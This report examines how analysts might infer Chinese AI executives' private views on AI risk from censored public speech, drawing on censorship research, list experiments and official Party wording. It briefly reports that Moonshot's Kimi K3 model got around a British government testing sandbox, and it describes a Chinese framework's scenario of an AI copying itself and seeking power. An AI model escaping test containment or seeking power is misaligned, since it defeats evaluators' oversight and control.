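# Inferring what Chinese technology executives privately believe about AI risk from censored public speech

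## What analysts are trying to infer and what stands in the way

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Leaders of the American companies have said publicly for years that the technology could end humanity, but sitting heads of the Chinese companies rarely say anything comparable. They speak under state censorship and official messaging, and they have to consider customers and investors, so their public statements are a poor guide to their private views. Analysts outside China still try to infer those views. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) recounts that Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to cooperate on AI "guardrails". The agreement gave the question some practical importance, because how Chinese developers would treat such limits depends partly on how dangerous they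 think their own work is.

On the American side, executives' public warnings about AI risk are easy to document. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, reviewed the record in late 2024 and found that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said AI could lead to human extinction. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down, and both Altman and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), attributed the call to a wish to keep market dominance.

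Chinese officials discuss AI risk publicly, so a ban on the whole subject does not explain why executives keep quiet. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces official concern about loss of control (AI systems acting in ways people can no longer direct or stop) to a September 2024 safety framework drawn up under the country's internet regulator. The 2025 version describes an AI that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power.

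Chinese scientists also talk publicly about AI risk. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should come first. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three more scientists who have been vocal on safety, two of whom head state-backed laboratories. The people who stay quiet are mostly those who run companies, which makes their silence odder.

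### The executives

The question concerns eight people above all.

- Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, seldom gives interviews. In one of them, in 2024, he said "Our destination is AGI", a line that the newsletter High Capacity quotes.
- Wu Yongming, also known as Eddie Wu, was still chief executive of Alibaba Group in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). He expects machines to do 99.9 percent of all cognitive work in the end, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported.
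- Tang Jie founded Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. He holds that AI security comes from openness and not from barriers, according to Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*.
- Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive. He thinks superintelligence could arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, as he said in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*.
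- Yang Zhilin is chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists him and Tang among the speakers at a Beijing summit on AGI that January. High Capacity quotes him as saying that he chose the company's name because he wanted to attempt a moonshot.
- Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax, has said publicly that the company is building toward AGI.
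- Robin Li, co-founder of Baidu, told a Paris conference in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away.
- Eric Xu holds Huawei's rotating chairmanship from October 2026 to the end of March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman* (2026). In September he said that Chinese AI was not yet powerful enough to see frontier risks, as the headline of Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) has it.

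### Five questions inside "worried about AI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

Someone who reports that an executive "is worried about AI" could be answering any of these questions:

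1. Is AGI or superintelligence near?
2. How likely is loss of control?
3. How serious is misuse, meaning people doing harm with AI on purpose?
4. Does the executive's own company add to the danger?
5. Should development slow down?

Analysts often slide from one of these to another, and the slide is usually a mistake. Take timelines and danger. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng says that AGI is in all likelihood achievable so long as one defines it sensibly, and that it has been Zhipu's goal since the company's first day. Asked about people's fear of losing their jobs, he answers that humanity has come through earlier upheavals, so AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and may even speed up human evolution. An American reader who hears "AGI is coming" tends to expect "and it might kill us" to follow. For Zhang it doesn't. (The question was about jobs, mind,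 so the answer is thin evidence of what he thinks about loss of control.)

AGI may also mean something more modest in Beijing than in San Francisco. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese labs define it as "smart enough to do human work", not godlike. American fears often involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* took from his conversation with Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, that China's AI community pays less attention to recursive self-improvement than to practical applications. If so, Liang can call AGI his destination without having in mind what frightened Altman in 2015.

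An executive may also worry about misuse of AI without worrying about loss of control, or the reverse. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how the 2025 framework handles the two separately. The framework's drafters propose keeping sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data to guard against weapons misuse. For loss of control, they propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the framework's acknowledgments, which shows that somebody at each company worked on a text that takes both dangers seriously, but very little about what Wu or Xu believes. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) also makes statements harder to interpret because it covers both "safety" and "security", so an executive who promises *anquan* may be thinking of hackers or of losing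 control of AI.

What executives believe about their own company's models is another separate question. An executive can consistently think that advanced AI is dangerous and that their own models are too weak to matter, and they may be wrong about their models. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British government testing sandbox in August 2026, but that doesn't show what Yang Zhilin thought of the incident.

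Someone who says "we should not slow down" may still think AI is dangerous. The most extreme example is American. According to accounts that The Obsolete Newsletter describes as multiple and independent, Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has privately dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". Milder cases are common. The Chinese experts in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) rejected a slowdown but asked for safety measures alongside innovation. A person might also want every lab to slow down together but refuse to go first.

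### What happens between a belief and the public record

State censorship is the most obvious filter on what executives say in public, though it is narrower than outsiders tend to assume. Yaqiu Wang lists some of what Chinese censors have removed: articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island", and warnings that AI will drag down creative work. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national online identity system would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Complaints about job losses and scams do circulate, especially when the writers frame them as a matter of responsible governance. These examples suggest that the censors care more about criticism of the state's choices than about pessimism over the technology. An executive who said that AI must stay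 under human control would be repeating Xi, while endorsing Amodei's slowdown would contradict state media and perhaps the official line (the position that authoritative party or government sources have taken on a question at a given date).

Most of the time no censor needs to act, because people censor themselves. They leave things unsaid, or soften them, for fear of consequences and without being ordered to. Chinese business leaders have reason to be afraid. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, dropped out of public view after criticising financial regulators, and in 2026 the authorities barred executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. Fear can also lead to preference falsification, which means stating in public a view that differs from the one held in private. This is much worse for an analyst than silence, because the statement can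 be mistaken for what the speaker believes.

Companies also manage what they say in public. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) describes a conference in Wuzhen where the founders of five celebrated Hangzhou start-ups appeared in person, but Liang Wenfeng sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, who voiced concern about AI's impact on society. We can't tell from the appearance alone whether Chen was expressing Liang's opinion, an agreed company message, or his own view.

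Even after all this, journalists and translators decide much of what reaches the analyst. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) points out that Chinese outlets swiftly translate interviews with figures like Altman, while English-speaking readers seldom encounter the views of Chinese public intellectuals. The Yicai Global report on Wu's speech mentions no dangers, but it is a short news item about a keynote that also launched a chip, so a reader can't tell whether Wu or the reporter left them out.

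Media coverage can obscure what an executive says about AI risk even without a censor. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the American programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity at some point loses control of it. The Obsolete Newsletter found the exchange in a paywalled extra segment, where the presenter, in a voice-over, interpreted "control" as a matter of disinformation and fake images.

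The result is a selection effect, meaning that the evidence analysts can see is not a representative sample of the whole. This can exaggerate executives' alarm as well as hide it. Censorship and caution probably reduce the number of alarming remarks, but foreign editors like to publish them, and one pessimistic sentence can get more coverage than an hour of optimism.

### Rival explanations of the silence

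In late April and early May 2026, a group of writers and researchers, mostly Western, spent nine days visiting nearly every major Chinese AI lab. Several wrote about the trip afterwards. Although they had attended many of the same meetings, they disagreed about what it meant that people at the labs said little about AI risk.

Interconnected (2026) found that few researchers philosophised much about what they were building. Several, at different labs, defined AGI in the same words, as the point when "the AI can replace me", with no hint of worry. Afra Wang (2026), in *Mandate of AI*, heard the same modest sentence and took it for "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of foreigners taking notes. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, by the American researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that broader questions about AI met with "simple confusion". Lambert first attributed the reluctance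 to comment to humility. Within days, on 7 May, he edited the piece to attribute the same reluctance to a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Many of the people he met were also students in their twenties, whose views are only indirect evidence of what Liang or Wu thinks.

At least four explanations could account for an executive's silence, and nothing says that the same one has to fit all eight people.

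Hidden worry is the first explanation that readers of censored speech turn to. Yaqiu Wang makes a similar argument about China as a whole, attributing the quiet AI debate there to "control, not consent". The evidence for control is strong, and it shows that a worried executive would have reason to keep quiet. It doesn't show that any given executive is worried, because a calm one would sound the same. If hidden worry is the right explanation, executives' private remarks should be darker than their public ones.

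Executives may have little worry to hide. The mood that Interconnected describes and a KPMG survey that Yaqiu Wang cites both fit this explanation. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States, though Wang warns that the Chinese respondents formed their opinions in a censored information environment. If executives do have little worry, their private and public remarks should roughly match. Interconnected also reports that researchers told visitors that everyone wants AI to be safe and that ensuring it is the government's job. Someone who thinks that way may be an in-between case, believing the danger is real but seeing no point in talking about it.

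Xu attributes the executives' calm to their distance from the most advanced models. Afra Wang supports this explanation, having found almost nobody in the Chinese labs who considered them near-peers of Silicon Valley, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the United States was about seven months ahead. But if the people at Anthropic are right about what they see coming, a lab seven months behind would face it within the year, so distance explains executives' calm about their own products better than their calm about the technology. Xu's explanation can still be tested, because it implies that executives should start to sound different as their models catch up.

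Commercial caution would keep executives quiet about AI risk even without Chinese censorship, as the United States shows. The Obsolete Newsletter found that Musk was the only sitting head of a Big Tech firm to say outright that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation but did not address the question. Even Altman and Amodei had shifted their public emphasis toward the benefits by late 2024, as their companies grew, though Amodei has since returned to emphasizing the risks.

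So the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Wu, Li and Xu run large, diversified technology companies, and their reticence looks much like Nadella's or Cook's. The start-up founders who say they are building AGI are closer to Altman and Amodei, and their silence is harder to explain as ordinary corporate caution. They do have a commercial motive, since Asia Society reports that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad, and talk of catastrophe could deter foreign customers. That motive applies least to Liang because DeepSeek, by the same account, has no conventional business model. But DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which gives him a different reason to be careful.

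## What research on Chinese censorship and self-censorship shows is missing

Political scientists have spent more than a decade measuring Chinese censorship, mostly by tracking what happens to ordinary people's social media posts and by asking citizens about the government in ways that let them answer safely. These studies weren't designed to study chief executives or AI, but they measure what censors remove and how much people's stated opinions differ from their private ones, which an analyst would otherwise have to guess.

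### What the censors delete

Most of the later debate starts from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before censors reached them, then checked repeatedly whether each post was still there. They chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, collected about 3.7 million posts on them and analysed a random 127,283. Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts, usually within a day, so detecting deletions requires collecting posts quickly.

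The researchers' ratings of how sensitive each topic was predicted deletion poorly. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the topics rated most sensitive, and 16 or 17 percent on the rest. The kind of event people were discussing predicted deletion much better. The researchers found 87 bursts of online discussion, matched each to an event in the news, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted at other times. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd offline, concerned someone who had organised such things before, or stirred the sort of nationalism that had brought people onto the streets in the past. For these events, the share deleted was 27 percentage points higher on average during the burst. For events concerning government policy it was 1 point lower, and for other news it was 4 points lower.

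Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. Around Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, they removed about 80 percent of both supportive and critical posts. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they removed about 10 percent of each. They left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal, but removed one praising the government's compensation for demolished homes because it was about the Fuzhou bombing. They also targeted a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds to the shops. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which they deleted at a high rate throughout.

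Many Chinese sites review posts before publishing them, and this design misses any post that is never published. In 2013 King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote their own posts, in an experiment reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts, randomly assigning which event each account wrote about and which side it took. Four of the events had collective action potential, including a village's clash with police over farmland taken for a golf course. Writing about one of these four raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points compared with writing about a policy story from the same weeks. Again, siding with the government made no difference.

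The experiment also revealed censorship that the earlier study couldn't observe. Sites held 40 percent of the team's posts for review and never published 63 percent of those, so outsiders could not have archived about a quarter of the posts. The sites used crude keyword filters to hold posts. If anything, the filters stopped posts that favoured the government slightly more often than posts that attacked it, since both sides use the same words.

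Taken at face value, this research is encouraging for anyone trying to infer what AI executives believe. On this account, censors would probably leave alone a founder's remark that AI might escape human control, because the founder isn't organising a protest. They would be far more likely to remove an open letter signed by engineers at six labs, whatever it said.

Other researchers think this account overstates the state's tolerance for criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that many of the posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official consultations, when the government was asking the public to criticise its proposals. Some of the criticism that the state appeared to tolerate may therefore have been criticism it had requested. They reanalysed the data, read leaked censorship directives and concluded that the thesis should be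 stated more conservatively.

The 2014 experiment is still partly open to their objection. The researchers randomly assigned who posted what, but they chose the topics themselves, and their policy stories included fines for driving through yellow lights and the abolition of the Golden Week holiday. Complaining about those policies is very different from questioning the Communist Party's right to rule. Shao (2018), in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, argues from a survey experiment that censors treat challenges to the Party's leading role differently from complaints about failing public services.

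The deletions that Yaqiu Wang lists fit the critics better than the original thesis. Censors removed articles urging Beijing to allow foreign AI tools, even though the articles weren't gathering a crowd. Lao Dongyan, a professor acting alone, lost her account after objecting to a single proposal. Criticising the technology itself is probably safer for an executive, though that is an extrapolation from posts about food prices and traffic fines.

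A deletion also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in government felt threatened. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a dataset of 28 million censored articles, most of them unrelated to politically threatening subjects. If censors routinely remove harmless material, the disappearance of an interview about AI is weaker evidence than it seems that officials found it threatening.

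### Who decides what comes down

The people who delete posts from Chinese websites usually work for the websites, not the government. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) traced how government orders reached these employees at Sina, the company behind the microblogging service Weibo, with the help of leaked logs and a former employee. Government agencies sent instructions over messaging apps to a government relations specialist at the company. The specialist passed them to managers in the censorship department, who passed them to the staff. The former employee called the orders "clear, direct and urgent" and said they specified which accounts and posts to remove.

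Companies sometimes disobey even clear censorship orders. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, analysed leaked documents from the same company and found that Sina Weibo disobeyed 16 percent of government directives. Sina didn't want to censor more strictly than Tencent, because users could move to Tencent's rival service. Miller therefore doubts that the state wants all the criticism that survives on Chinese platforms, since companies leave some of it up to keep their users.

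King and colleagues saw the companies' discretion firsthand when, as part of the 2014 project, they bought standard software and set up their own Chinese social media site, closed to everyone but themselves. By default, the software reviewed no posts. The site's owner could choose to screen them by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The support staff explained what other customers did to satisfy the authorities and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. People in the business told the researchers that the exact requirements were uncertain. The researchers suspect that this vagueness is sometimes useful to the state, because it is easier to keep people away from a vague limit than a clear one.

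An executive's remark can disappear because a regulator ordered its deletion, because a platform employee guessed that a regulator would want it gone, or because the executive's own press office asked for its removal. Only a regulator's order is direct evidence of the official line. A remark that stays up is just as ambiguous, because it may have official approval or the platform may have cared more about its readers than about what regulators wanted.

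### Fear, friction and flooding

The post-counting studies have a larger limitation, which King and colleagues acknowledge, in that they miss self-censorship. King and colleagues suspected that threats, and the silence threats produce, mattered more than anything else they had failed to measure, and that the government cared most about the conversations they couldn't observe.

Margaret Roberts, the third member of the team, later sorted censorship into three mechanisms: fear, friction and flooding (*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts, 2017). Fear is the threat of punishment, meant to make people censor themselves. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as when the Great Firewall blocks a foreign website that a reader could still open with a VPN. Flooding buries awkward information under distracting material. Roberts and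 her co-authors estimate that people working at the government's direction write about 448 million social media posts a year for this purpose, most of them cheerleading.

Of these mechanisms, ordinary users mostly meet friction and flooding, often without noticing. In one of Roberts's surveys, only half of urban internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed. The authorities reserve fear for prominent people, and Roberts names journalists, activists, academics, entertainers and anyone with a large online following. She doesn't name chief executives, but judging by the treatment of Jack Ma and the Manus executives, they belong on the list.

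Friction probably does little to limit what the eight executives read. Roberts found that people who get around the firewall have more money and education than those who don't, and more interest in foreign information. Liang Wenfeng or Yang Zhilin could read anything Altman or Amodei has published about extinction, so if either of them seems unbothered, ignorance of the argument is unlikely to be the reason.

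Fear is the remaining mechanism, and the deletion studies cannot measure it because a remark that someone is too afraid to make leaves no deleted post to count. The posts in those studies came from people the state seldom punishes for what they write, or from researchers posing as such people. Roberts reports that bloggers who lose a post after misjudging what is allowed tend to be angry rather than afraid, but an executive who makes the same mistake can lose a company. King and colleagues note that the authorities can shut down a private site but more often put pressure on its leadership. The 80 percent and 10 percent figures are therefore no guide to an executive's position.

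The figures are also old. Roberts testified in 2017 that Xi Jinping had expanded the censorship laws and that punishments for speech had increased but still mainly targeted prominent people. In a later interview, Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, she described a shift from deleting posts by hand towards automatic methods, such as blocking an image in the messaging app WeChat when it matches one in a database.

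### AI companies as censors

Heads of AI companies are in an unusual position in this system because they have to build censorship into their own products. Rules the Chinese government issued in summer 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. 238 services went through this process in 2024.

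How thoroughly companies comply is the subject of Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, four Chinese and five American, and repeated each question in up to 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, the models refused to answer at these rates:

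| Model | Origin | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60 percent |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36 percent |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 32 percent |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | China | 10 percent |
| Five American models | United States | 0 to 2.8 percent |

DeepSeek's model also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

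Censored training data might explain such results without the companies acting deliberately, so Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Refusals fell, but the gap between English and Chinese within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That second gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models are just weaker. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 rules. But Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic roots could explain its openness, and that their data can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

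Even on the cautious reading, four of the eight executives (Liang, Li, Tang and Zhang) have led companies whose models decline to discuss a list of political subjects. These companies employ people to know what the regulator will accept, and they need its permission to launch their products. Such executives therefore know the limits on speech better than nearly anyone outside the government, and are less likely to cross one by accident. If one of them says something startling about AI risk, the likelier explanations are that the remark was permissible or that the speaker knowingly took a chance.

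Censorship duties also make the word "safety" ambiguous. In early 2024, Yu tested four Chinese chatbots for *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* and described two layers of control: a keyword filter and, beneath it, the "alignment" training that American labs use to make models behave well, here used partly to enforce political correctness. DeepSeek's technical report at the time described safety data on "various sensitive topics" and a group of twenty people who wrote test cases for the model. This may have been a serious safety effort, but an unknown share of it went into keeping the chatbot out of political trouble. When an executive talks about heavy spending on *anquan*, some of that money may also be going to political compliance.

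None of the 145 questions is about whether AI is dangerous. A model's silence about Liu Xiaobo is evidence of what its maker has to do to stay in business, and the company would have to do it whether or not its executives privately feared superintelligence.

### What people leave unsaid

Opinions that people never voice are harder to count than deleted posts, but survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual having to admit it.

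Suppose a thousand people read three harmless statements: I like spicy food, I get up early, I would sooner take a train than fly. Each person reports only how many of the three they agree with, and the average comes to 1.6. Another thousand, chosen at random from the same pool, read the same three plus a fourth, "I trust the national government", and their average is 2.3. Because chance made the groups alike, the additional 0.7 has to come from the additional statement, so about 70 percent of people agree with it. If 92 percent say yes when an interviewer asks them outright, the gap is 22 percentage points, and researchers take that gap as their measure of preference falsification. A respondent who answers "2" has given nothing away. (One who answers "0" has, which is why researchers try to pick harmless statements that hardly anyone would reject all together.)

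List experiments in China have produced widely varying estimates, and Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several of them. Wenfang Tang placed one in the 2013 World Values Survey and found trust in the national government only about 4 percentage points lower than direct questions had suggested. Later experiments found much less support. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) estimated self-censorship at 16 to 22 percentage points and found it most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

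The largest gaps in Hickel's comparison come from Carter, Carter and Schick (2024). They ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people in each and quotas to match the census. Direct questions produced the near-unanimity familiar from other Chinese polls, and the lists did not:

| Statement | Agree when asked directly (June 2020) | Agree according to the list experiments |
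|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94 percent | 65 to 70 percent |
| The government works for the people | 91 percent | about 65 percent |
| China's system of government is best | 86 percent | just over 50 percent |

Respondents also hid their fear. Of those who told the researchers directly that they wouldn't join a protest, 8 percent gave fear of the consequences as the reason. Using the lists, the researchers estimated that fear held back nearly 40 percent of all respondents. Carter and her colleagues treat their estimates of support as upper bounds, because people who suspect the state is watching an online survey may not trust the list either.

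The two studies disagree about how much the sort of people who become executives self-censor. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among the rich and urban. In the 2020 surveys, income and living in a city made no consistent difference, and university graduates were more supportive of the government than people with little schooling, even when they answered through a list experiment. An analyst therefore can't take a falsification rate from either study and apply it to Eddie Wu.

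Some researchers doubt that the falsification is widespread. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, compared how often people in different countries skip questions about their government with how often they skip harmless ones. In many authoritarian states people skipped the political questions no more than people in democracies did, which suggested to Shen and Truex that such questions may not be very sensitive there. They did find more self-censorship in countries where nobody competes in elections for the top office, and China is one of those. They also report experiments by Lei and Lu in which labelling a survey as Party-affiliated didn't lead Chinese respondents to give more politically correct answers.

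These results deserve weight, but neither rules out hidden dissent. A nervous respondent can safely answer "satisfied" instead of skipping a question, and a Party label changes little for someone who already assumed the state could see the survey. China Leadership Monitor also raises the possibility that some Chinese respondents treat a survey as a test with a right answer, because they sat exams on Party ideology at school. They might give the approved answer without feeling afraid, or even without privately disagreeing with it.

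The study closest to the executives' situation is Jiang and Yang's 2016 article, which Shen and Truex cite as evidence of falsification in China. It uses a nationwide survey that was under way in 2006 when a political purge hit Shanghai. Jiang and Yang used the survey's questions to separately measure the support people expressed and the support they actually felt. After the purge, expressed support in Shanghai rose dramatically while actual support fell. The divergence was widest among people who had access to alternative information and were vulnerable to state sanctions.

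That is a fair description of someone running a Chinese AI company. The weak point is the measure of "actual" support, which still relies on survey answers and depends on the researchers' choice of questions. But a recent experiment in Kazakhstan points to the same conclusion. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa tested whether subtle reminders of surveillance make people hold back political opinions. They did, and the people who held back were the politically informed.

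If executives react as Shanghai residents did, the timing of a statement matters as much as its wording. Praise for the government's handling of AI is weakest as evidence of private belief just after the authorities have made an example of someone, as they did with Manus. An analyst who treats increased praise at such a moment as sincere could conclude that executives' private opinion of the government has improved when it has worsened.

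### From survey respondents to chief executives

If Chinese citizens overstate their support for the government by more than 25 points, it doesn't follow that executives overstate their calm about AI by a similar amount. The most basic of several reasons is that a list experiment only estimates opinion across a group. Even in the 2020 surveys, about seven in ten of the people who professed support for Xi seem to have meant it, and the method can't identify which ones.

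The experiment also wouldn't work on the executives themselves, because there are too few of them. In the example with two groups of a thousand, the estimate is good to within about 8 percentage points either way, assuming a typical standard deviation of 0.9 in individual answers. With eight executives split into two groups of four, the margin is about 125 points either way, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

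Survey respondents tick boxes alone, with some promise of anonymity, while executives speak on the record to regulators and customers at once, often from a prepared text. The pressure on executives to say the right thing is therefore presumably stronger. But they can also avoid speaking with less awkwardness than most surveys allow, as when Liang sends Chen Deli to the conference. Fear may therefore lead executives to stay away more than to make false statements, and a reassurance they volunteer deserves a little more weight than one given in reply to a journalist.

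Some executives may also have no settled private belief about AI risk to infer. Most adults have some feeling about their government, and a well-designed survey can hope to recover it. But whether people will lose control of a future AI system is a technical forecasting question on which specialists disagree wildly, and a busy founder may never have thought it through enough to settle on an answer.

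The hardest problem is working out which way political pressure has distorted a statement. Everyone in China knows the approved answer to "Do you support Xi Jinping?", so falsification inflates support and researchers know to adjust their estimates downwards. On AI the pressure runs both ways, because officials warn about loss of control while state media reject calls for a slowdown. An executive who doesn't fear loss of control has a reason to express some fear, and one who is badly frightened has a reason not to say that development should slow. Researchers therefore have to establish the direction of the pressure on a particular question at a particular date before they can correct a statement for it.

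## Separating official formulas from an executive's own words

An official formula, or *tifa* in Chinese, is a fixed wording that the party-state sets and that officials, media and companies repeat. An executive who uses one shows that they know the approved wording, but reveals very little about what they believe. Analysts therefore mark the formulas in a statement and concentrate on the rest, which is often only a sentence or two.

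### Where the method comes from

*Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), the classic account by the historian Michael Schoenhals, describes how the Party's propaganda authorities tell officials and editors which wordings are correct and which to drop. Schoenhals argues that this is a way of exercising power, because people who may use only certain phrases find some arguments hard to make. A change in an official wording is therefore probably deliberate.

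Qian Gang, a former managing editor of the newspaper *Southern Weekend* who later worked at the China Media Project in Hong Kong, tracked official formulas by counting how often they appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. He charted the counts to see which phrases were gaining official backing and which were fading. He also sorted political vocabulary by colour, from deep red for the most orthodox Party language to deep blue for phrases that editors could not print.

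Alice Miller, a former US government analyst of Chinese media, and Paul Godwin describe in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013) how Beijing grades its warnings to other countries. A statement in the government's name outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's answer at a briefing. In the *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks an article signed "Commentator", which outranks an ordinary signed comment. A reader who ignores these ranks can mistake one columnist's anger for a decision by the leadership.

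They all studied the Party and its press, but a businessman at a press conference has more freedom to choose his words than a *People's Daily* editor. An unusual phrase from Eddie Wu of Alibaba may just be how he talks, while the same phrase in an editorial would almost certainly mean something.

### The procedure

For a remark about AI, the method has five steps.

1. Date the statement by the day the executive spoke, not the day somebody published it.
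2. Find the official line on that date, using only speeches, rules and Party media that had already appeared.
3. Mark every phrase that repeats a formula, working in Chinese if a Chinese text exists.
4. Rank the source of each formula by authority.
5. Read what remains, and ask which question about AI it answers.

Statements are easy to misdate. On 7 October, ITHome (IT之家) reported remarks by Huawei's Eric Xu in *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026). Huawei had published them two days earlier, but Xu had made them on 17 September. An analyst who used the October date would be comparing Xu's words with three weeks of state commentary published after he spoke.

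The easiest way to find formulas is to look for repeated strings of characters. On 24 July 2026 the website of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published a commentary on AI escaping control by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. It contains a fifty-character passage calling for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for AI to stay under human control at all times. The same passage appears word for word in 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which the site published on 27 November. Both writers presumably copied it from Xi Jinping's speech on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China lists most of the same items in her account of the speech for DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments.

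Executives rarely copy at that length. They paraphrase, so the analyst has to judge whether "we should develop AI but manage the risks" is an official formula reworded informally or a thought that anybody might have.

Official statements on AI in 2026 can be roughly ranked by authority, with Xi's own speeches and the Five-Year Plan at the top, followed by regulators' rules, then essays in the printed *Qiushi*, then ministers' signed articles and spokespeople's answers, and finally website commentaries and the *Global Times*. A statement's rank affects how much pressure an executive is under to repeat it. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who attended the Shanghai conference, told DigiChina that companies interpret the leaders' careful language there and may benefit from aligning with it. A company head who speaks about AI governance at all is nearly obliged to repeat Xi,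 but nobody has to repeat the *Global Times*, so an executive who does has made more of a choice.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

The word *anquan* is the hardest to interpret because it means both safety and security. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu and Huawei, the companies of six of the eight executives. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on guarding against catastrophic AI risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks Singer was too hopeful, and points to standards that the internet regulator issued in March 2025 with input from ten of the seventeen signatories. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. They require developers to keep a bank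 of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions tests whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

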